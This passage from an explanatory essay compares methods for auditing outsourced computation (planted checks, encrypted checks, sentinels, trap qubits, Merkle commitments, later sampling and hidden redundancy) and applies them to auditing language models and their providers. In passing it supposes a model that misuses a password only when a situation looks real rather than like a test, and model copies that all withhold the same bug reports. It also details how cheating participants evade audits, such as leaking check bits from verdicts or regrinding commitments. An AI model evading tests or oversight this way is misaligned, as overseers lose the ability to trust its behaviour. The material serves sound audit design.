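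(c!)² / (2c)!

The chance of cheating undetected is one in 252 for c = 5 and one in 184,756 for c = 10. Requiring the copies to agree greatly reduces this chance. Suppose the supervisor instead ran 10 separate rounds of one check and one copy, each with a one-in-two chance of cheating undetected. If all the answers again had to agree, the overall chance would be one in 1,024.

At c = 10, the participant performs 20 encrypted computations to produce one answer, and the supervisor performs 10 of them in advance. For a single input, the supervisor would save work by computing F(x) itself. The method is worthwhile if the supervisor has plenty of time beforehand but little once x arrives, or if it can reuse the checks for many inputs.

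### What a verdict gives away

Reusing the checks is dangerous because an encrypted check that appears twice is easy to spot. Chung and colleagues used an idea from Gennaro, Gentry and Parno to prevent this. They put the whole message inside a second layer of encryption, with a new key each time. The participant does all its work under this layer and never sees the individual items, so it cannot notice that some of them have been used before.

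The participant can still learn about the checks from whether it passed. Suppose the supervisor always uses the same single check. Working under the outer encryption, the participant can follow a rule such as "give a wrong answer to any item whose first digit is 1". It cannot see which items the rule affected, but if the supervisor rejects the result, the check's first digit is 1, and if the supervisor accepts it, the digit is 0. In the next round, the participant applies the rule to the second digit.

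Each verdict reveals only one binary digit of the check, but if the supervisor keeps using that check despite the rejections, the participant will know 30 digits after 30 rounds. A fresh encryption would match all 30 only about once in a billion times, so the participant can then answer correctly when they match and falsely when they do not, without breaking the encryption.

Chung and colleagues therefore guarantee their method only until the first rejection, unless the supervisor keeps its verdicts secret. After a rejection, the supervisor needs new checks. Preparing them takes a lot of computing, so they also show how to outsource the preparation, which requires a few more messages. In another version, the supervisor prepares new checks in the background while the old ones are in use. This version is meant for participants who occasionally make honest errors, because otherwise every hardware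 fault would halt the work.

Verdicts are hard to keep secret when pay depends on them. Carbunar and Tripunitara faced this problem with ringers in *Payments for Outsourced Computations*. In their scheme, the supervisor locks a digital payment that the participant can recover only by finding all the genuine ringers, and a bank then redeems it. A participant who has found 12 ringers could stop, try to collect the payment, and resume searching only if the bank refused. The bank therefore allows only one attempt, as Golle and Mironov had proposed.

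Participants also need protection from a supervisor who locks up a worthless payment. One of Carbunar and Tripunitara's designs lets participants recover the payment even if a few pieces are bad, but it also lets them collect before finishing the job. In their final design, the supervisor prepares several sets of ringers. The participant picks all but one to open and inspect, then works on the remaining set. With 20 sets, an honest participant can collect at least 95% of the time.

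Similar leaks occur in ordinary audits. If a labeling platform shows a worker's exact score after each batch of 1,000 photographs, the worker can test whether a photograph is a check by deliberately mislabeling it. If the score drops from 50 out of 50 to 49, that photograph was a check. The supervisor can limit what workers learn by reporting scores less often and less precisely.

### Sentinels and trap qubits

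Encryption takes much less computation when the participant only has to store data. A company that rents space for its backups wants to check that the storage provider still has the files without downloading them all. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, have the company encrypt a file, insert random blocks called *sentinels*, and shuffle everything. Encrypted blocks also look random, so the provider cannot tell the sentinels from the file. The company periodically asks for the blocks at some of the sentinels' positions. If the provider has lost a fifth of the blocks, each sentinel has about a one-in-five chance of being lost.

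Sentinels are likely to miss the loss of a few blocks, so the company also adds enough redundant data to repair small losses. The sentinels only have to catch damage too extensive to repair. In Juels and Kaliski's example, the redundant data can repair up to 16 corrupted blocks in each group of 255. The shuffling hides which blocks belong to the same group. A provider who knew this could ruin the file by corrupting 17 blocks in one group, without touching a sentinel.

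The example is a two-gigabyte file with a million sentinels. Sentinels and redundant data together add about 15% to its size. The company asks for 1,000 sentinels per audit, enough for one audit a day for almost three years. If the provider has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks, each audit has at least a 71% chance of detecting it, and the chance of missing it 12 times in a row is less than one in a million. The 71% is cautious because it allows for a provider who still returns a corrupted block correctly up to three times in four. If the provider has deleted 0.5% of the blocks, the chance of detection is about 99%.

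The company can use each sentinel only once, because asking for it reveals that it is a sentinel. As Juels and Kaliski note, a provider can also pass every audit and then refuse to hand over the file.

In quantum computing, a planted check can stay hidden however much computing power the participant has. *Unconditionally verifiable blind computation* (Fitzsimons and Kashefi, 2012) describes such a check for a supervisor who can prepare single qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, but needs the participant's quantum computer to do the calculation. The participant links the qubits together, then measures them one by one at angles the supervisor specifies.

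The supervisor conceals the calculation by preparing each qubit with a secret random angle and shifting its instructions to match. It also tosses a coin for each qubit to decide whether to flip the result. According to *Verification of quantum computation* (2017), the supervisor can then add *trap qubits* at random positions and surround them with dummy qubits that separate them from the rest. The supervisor knows the correct result for each trap, but the participant can't distinguish traps from other qubits. As *Composable security of delegated quantum computation* (2013) summarizes it, a wrong result on a trap shows that the participant has departed from the instructions, and if every trap is right, the supervisor can trust the calculation up to a small, known error.

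The laboratory test in *Experimental verification of quantum computations* (2013) had too few qubits to run traps alongside the calculation. The researchers instead put the traps in separate runs and mixed these randomly with the real runs. The quantum computer could not distinguish the two kinds of run. Larger versions face practical obstacles. Real devices prepare qubits imperfectly, so a wrong trap result may be accidental, though later work proved that the method tolerates some imperfection. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) adds that different kinds of hardware are hard to combine, and suggests that practical use may depend on systems that join light and matter.

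### Why encryption does not hide a task from the model

A language model is also a function that turns an input into an output, so a supervisor could in principle use Chung and colleagues' method to audit a company that runs one. Suppose a customer pays for a large model, and the company is tempted to substitute a smaller, cheaper one whenever a request does not look like a test. If every request is encrypted, the company cannot tell which ones it can safely answer with the smaller model.

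Running a language model entirely under encryption is still far too slow to be practical. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, this way on one Nvidia H100 processor. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply took 544 seconds. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take more than 16 hours, and running 10 checks and 10 copies of the request would take nearly two weeks. The customer must also run the model to prepare the checks, which is impossible if the company keeps the model's weights secret.

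Even if encryption added no computing overhead, it would hide the task only from the company. Decrypting the result of an encrypted computation gives the same output the function would have produced from the unencrypted input. So a model that uses a stray password when a situation looks real, but leaves it alone when the situation looks like a test, will do the same when its input is encrypted. The information a probe could find in its activations is still there in encrypted form and still affects the output. Volkswagen's software would likewise have recognized an emissions test if it had run on encrypted sensor readings.

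The checks of Chung and colleagues are encrypted strings of zeros, so passing them would show only that the company ran the agreed model, not how that model treats customers. To learn how it treats customers, the supervisor needs checks with realistic content, and the model can recognize those from their content even if the company can't read them.

Encryption also makes it harder for the company to supervise its own model. The company cannot screen requests for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, if it cannot read them. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) therefore proposes a filter that works on encrypted text. The company also could not search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, since only the holder of the key could do so.

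## Choosing what to check after the work is done

The supervisor can avoid recognition by planting no checks. The participant completes a batch of real tasks and submits the answers, and the supervisor then picks some of the tasks at random and verifies them. A recognizer cannot help the participant, because the supervisor chooses which tasks to verify only after the work is done. If the supervisor verifies a share p of the tasks, the deterrence condition returns to L > g/p. The score also measures performance on real tasks directly, whether or not anyone could have built checks that resemble them.

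### Committing to the results

The photograph company needs no special technique for this, because it has all the answers before it chooses which ones to check, and the worker can no longer change them.

Choosing what to check after the work is done is harder when there are too many results to send. Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, imagine a customer who pays $200 to have someone score 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together, and wants to see only the best 100. The customer could ask afterwards for a few other scores at random, but a participant who skipped most of the work could calculate those few on request.

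Du and colleagues solved this problem in *Uncheatable Grid Computing* (2004). The participant has to use a Merkle tree to commit to every result before learning which ones the supervisor will check. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) defines a Merkle tree as a binary tree in which every internal node stores the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its two children. Murugesan and Du's example has eight results, the first four of which are 3, 8, 18 and 7.

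1. The participant hashes 3 and 8 together to get C, and 18 and 7 together to get D.
2. It hashes C and D to get A, and treats the other four results the same way to get B. The hash of A and B is the root, R.
3. It sends R to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor picks a result at random, say the second. The participant sends 8, along with 3, D and B.
5. The supervisor does the second task itself to see whether 8 is right. It then hashes 3 with 8, the outcome with D, and that outcome with B. If it ends up at R, the 8 was already in the tree when the participant committed.

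A participant who skipped the second task and put in a made-up number cannot replace it with 8 now, because it is practically impossible to find different values that lead to the same R. The proof for each sample is short because it needs only one value per level of the tree. A tree over a million results has about 20 levels. Murugesan and Du applied the scheme to a docking program, which scores how well a candidate drug fits a protein. The supervisor checked 1,000 of about 10 billion scores by repeating the calculations. Sending all the scores would have taken 20 gigabytes, compared with 0.53 megabytes for the scheme.

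### How many samples are enough

Suppose a participant does a share r of the tasks and guesses the rest, and each guess is right with probability q. A random sample lands on a finished task with probability r, and the participant passes. With probability 1 − r it lands on a guess, which passes with probability q. The chance of passing one sample is therefore r + (1 − r)q, and the chance of passing m independent samples is

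(r + (1 − r)q)^m

With r and q both 0.5, the participant passes each sample with probability 0.75, so the chance of passing all 33 samples is below 0.0001. The formula does not include the number of tasks, so 33 samples are enough for this participant whether the batch has a thousand tasks or 10 billion, but some other participants require more.

| Share of work done (r) | Chance that a guess is right (q) | Samples needed for survival below 0.0001 |
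|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 180 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1,838 |

Later sampling catches frequent cheating more reliably than rare cheating. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) on the client's data. If the training takes 200 steps and the auditor checks 10, the chance of detection is 41% when 10 steps are false, 23% when five are, and 5% when one is.

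A single false step can matter a great deal if it inserts a hidden flaw. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, face the same difficulty in checking whether a provider ran the agreed model on a customer's request. They divide a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts and always check the two that contain the request and the answer. If they also check three of the other 161 at random, the chance of finding a single false part among them is 3/161, or 1.9%. An auditor would have to run the audit 37 times on the same falsehood to have an even chance of finding it.

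### Keeping the draw out of the participant's hands

When the sample is drawn after the work is done, the checks no longer have to be hidden. The draw only has to be unpredictable, which is easier to arrange. Murugesan and Du list a version of the scheme that needs no messages after the commitment. Such a version usually calculates the sample from the commitment itself, so that both sides can work it out. But a participant can then invent some results, build the tree, see which tasks are in the sample, and, if the sample is unfavorable, change an invented result and try again. Lim and Yong measured one such attempt on a small language model at 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a participant with a one-in-13,000 chance of passing 33 samples would find a favorable tree in less than three minutes on average.

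The draw must therefore use randomness that does not exist until after the commitment. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for verifying the training of neural networks, suggests the hash of the next block on a public ledger. Xia and colleagues' design uses a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. Lim and Yong add that the supervisor must accept only one commitment per job, because a participant who registers a hundred can wait for the draw and submit whichever one passes. The supervisor must also treat a refusal to answer as a failure, because a cheating participant may otherwise refuse after seeing an unfavorable sample.

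Checking suspicious results more often can shorten or lengthen an audit, depending on how the work was falsified. Xia and colleagues identify unusual steps from two figures the provider reports for each step, the change in the model's error and the size of the update. In their tests, the group of most unusual steps contained nine of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the model), but only one of 15 skipped updates. Sampling that group more heavily cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with falsified learning rates, but with skipped updates the audit took 38% longer than uniform sampling would have. The researchers also set the number of samples knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know.

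The participant can also exploit targeting, because dishonest work that looks ordinary is now less likely to be checked. The supervisor should keep a minimum sampling rate for every kind of task and use only the remaining checks on suspicious ones. A kind of task that staff never verify, perhaps because it takes too long, is as unprotected as the night photographs were.

### What later checking costs

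Somebody has to redo or judge every sampled task, which is the work planted checks were meant to avoid. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* objects to Du and colleagues' scheme for this reason. The burden is trivial when only one calculation in 10 million is checked, but not when the tasks are few and large.

Redoing a task may also mean redoing what came before it. In fine-tuning, each step starts from the result of the last, so the auditor has to restart from the nearest earlier saved copy of the model. If the provider saves a copy every 10 steps, checking a random step means running 5.5 steps on average. Checking ten samples from a run of 200 steps could require more than a quarter of the work of the whole run, though the auditor also checks the intervening steps. The two computers must also get the same arithmetic results, because tiny rounding differences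 can make an honest provider fail. Xia and colleagues fixed the order of the calculations and reproduced 2,100 steps exactly. *SciCheck* instead measures how far the repeated segment ends from the reported one, relative to how far the model moved.

The participant can take on some of the checking by supplying a cryptographic proof that it did the sampled work correctly. For Lim and Yong's run of a 70-billion-parameter model, proving five of the 163 parts took 1,259 seconds. Verifying the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require access to the model's weights.

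Sometimes nobody can establish the right answer, as with many comparisons of chatbot replies. In a real firearms case, a second examiner can agree or disagree with the first, but neither knows which gun fired the bullet. A blind sample is better in firearms work because the laboratory fired the gun itself, so it knows which gun was used.

Planting may not be cheaper when staff can find the answers. Suppose each of the photograph company's batches has 950 real photographs, each assigned to one worker. A worker's label costs 3 cents, and a trusted answer from staff costs 50 cents. The company wants every skipped photograph to have about a 5% chance of being checked, with a penalty of 20g. The table shows the cost of auditing one batch.

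| Method | Trusted answers | Extra labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting, new checks for every batch | 50 | 50 | $26.50 |
| Planting, each check used in 20 batches | 2.5 | 50 | $2.75 |
| Planting, new checks, but t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 | 200 | 200 | $106.00 |
| Later sampling | 48 | 0 | $24.00 |
| Second copies of 25 photographs | 1 | 25 | $1.25 |

A trusted answer costs the same whether staff work it out before or after the batch. Planting saves money in the second row only because the company reuses the answers, and reuse makes the checks easier to recognize. In the third row, participants can partly recognize the checks, so the company needs four times as many for the same deterrent. Planting is cheap and safe mainly where the answer comes free with the task, as with ringers or a vial of blood from a vendor.

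### Giving the same task to several participants

The method in the last row of the table is redundancy. The company sends 25 photographs to a second worker and compares the answers. Of the resulting 975 assignments, 50 share a photograph with another assignment, so the risk to a worker who skips one is again about 5%. If honest workers are right 98% of the time, they will disagree on about one of the 25 photographs, and staff settle that one. The method costs so little because a second label is cheap and tests two workers at once.

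Comparing two workers' answers to the same task assumes that the workers are independent. It fails when colluders hold every copy of a task, as with the grid workers described earlier. Szajda, Lawson and Owen calculate how few colluders this takes in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations*. When each of N tasks goes out twice, a group can expect to hold both copies of at least one task once its share of the participants reaches 1/√N, or one in a thousand for a million tasks. One person can also register many accounts. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for signals from extraterrestrials, had more than 5,000 new user names on some days.

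Golle and Stubblebine, in *Distributed Computing with Payout*, propose a framework for deterring paid participants from claiming credit for work they have not done. As Szajda and colleagues describe the scheme, the supervisor varies the number of copies so that colluders cannot tell whether they hold them all. A share (1 − c)c^(i−1) of the tasks goes out in i copies. With c = 0.5, half the tasks have one copy, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. A million tasks then make two million copies, of which 500,000 are the only copy of their task. A participant who holds one copy therefore has a 25% chance that nobody else has the task, and a 75% chance of getting caught if it cheats. In general, a small group that holds k copies gets caught with probability

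1 − (1 − c)^(k+1)

The risk rises with k, which Szajda and colleagues regard as a waste. Sensible colluders will cheat only where they hold a single copy, so the extra protection elsewhere achieves nothing. Their "Balanced distribution" makes the risk the same for every k. To catch cheats with probability α, the number of tasks with i copies is

N × [(1 − α)/α] × λ^i / i!, where λ = ln(1/(1 − α))

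This is a Poisson distribution without the zero. It works because, however many copies the colluders hold, the number that others hold follows the same Poisson distribution with the zero included. The chance that no one else holds a copy is always e^(−λ), which equals 1 − α. The table compares the plans for a million tasks.

| | Two copies of everything | Golle and Stubblebine | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
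| Tasks with one copy | 0 | 500,000 | 462,098 |
| Tasks with two copies | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 320,302 |
| Tasks with three copies | 0 | 125,000 | 148,010 |
| Tasks with four or more | 0 | 125,000 | about 69,600 |
| Total copies | 2,000,000 | about 2,000,000 | about 1,848,000 |
| Risk when colluders hold one copy | nearly 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Risk when colluders hold two copies | 0 | 87.5% | 75% |

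At a 75% risk of being caught, a loss of just over 1.33g deters cheating, compared with 20g at a 5% risk. The protection weakens slowly as the group of colluders grows. If they control a share p of all copies, the Balanced distribution catches them with probability 1 − (1 − α)^(1−p), which is 71% when they control a tenth and 67% when they control a fifth.

The number of copies per task must have a maximum, and colluders who hold that many copies of one task know that no others exist. In this example the maximum is 11, and Szajda and colleagues protect the five tasks with 11 copies by adding two planted checks with 12 copies each.

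Hidden copies deter cheating better than they correct mistakes. Nearly half the tasks in the Balanced plan go to only one participant, so an honest error in one of those tasks goes unnoticed. The supervisor can require at least two copies of every task, but then even a 50% chance of catching colluders requires an average of 2.26 copies per task.

Disagreement also doesn't show who is wrong. Silaghi and colleagues use past votes to find out. They first identify participants who submitted bad results independently, then look for groups that outvoted participants not identified in the first step. Their method needs at least three votes per task, and the simulations in which it worked had an honest majority.

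### Copies of one language model

Copies of the same language model can agree on a wrong answer without communicating, because they share weights and therefore many of the same mistakes. Suppose each copy mislabels 5% of photographs in a yes-or-no task, including 4% that every copy gets wrong. Two copies will then disagree on only about 2% of the photographs. A supervisor who assumes that their errors are independent will infer an error rate of about 1%, a fifth of the true figure.

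Misconduct can coincide in the same way. If a model withholds a certain kind of bug report, every copy may withhold it, and no copy needs to know how many others have the task. The copies then behave like one participant who controls every assignment, so p = 1 and the Balanced distribution's chance of detection is zero.

Random variation in the replies, or a differently worded prompt, will remove some shared errors but not those that come from training. Models from different developers are a better choice, though they may have been trained on much of the same text. The supervisor can measure how often two models make the same errors by giving them tasks with known answers. If each gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong and their errors are independent, they should share about 2.5 errors. If they share 30, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. The same concern applies when the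 supervisor samples finished work and a copy of the model judges it.

*VeriLLM* (2025) addresses a different risk, that a checker copies someone else's answer instead of doing the work. It requires each checker to commit to its result before any of them reveals one. This prevents copying, but two checkers that miss the same error will still agree.

### Choosing a method and combining them

The choice depends mostly on who can establish the right answer, and when.

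| Situation | Method to start with |
|---|---|
| Staff can verify a finished task at a tolerable cost | Later sampling |
| Nobody can verify a real task, but the supervisor can build one with a known answer | Planting |
| The misconduct is too rare or too harmful to wait for in real work | Planting, before the participant gets real access |
| Second answers are cheap and participants are independent | Redundancy, with a hidden number of copies |
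| Participants are copies of one model | Later sampling, with people or an unrelated model as judges |

Randomly sampling finished work can also test whether planted checks measure real performance. Suppose a participant passes 98% of 200 planted checks, but staff find only 90% of 200 randomly chosen real answers correct. The gap is more than three standard errors, so either the checks are easier than real work or the participant treats them differently. The supervisor can repeat this comparison a few times a year and use the cheaper planted checks in between.

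Redundancy and later sampling can also each catch errors that the other misses. Staff can settle every disagreement and verify a random sample of the tasks on which participants agreed. If four of 100 agreed answers turn out to be wrong, the participants share errors that more copies would not have revealed. A committee can verify the work when staff cannot. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, the provider commits before the protocol draws a sample, and a committee then repeats the sampled work and decides by majority. The supervisor avoids this labor but has to trust that most of the committee is honest.

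*IMMACULATE* (2026) combines planted requests with a later check to test whether a company runs the language model it advertises. The auditor sends requests like an ordinary customer, and the company returns each answer with a commitment to the numbers used to produce it. The auditor then reveals itself and demands proof that those numbers came from the right model. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, but its requests must still look ordinary, or the company could run the advertised model only for the auditor. If any customer could demand proof for a randomly chosen past request, the company couldn't pick out the requests that would be checked.
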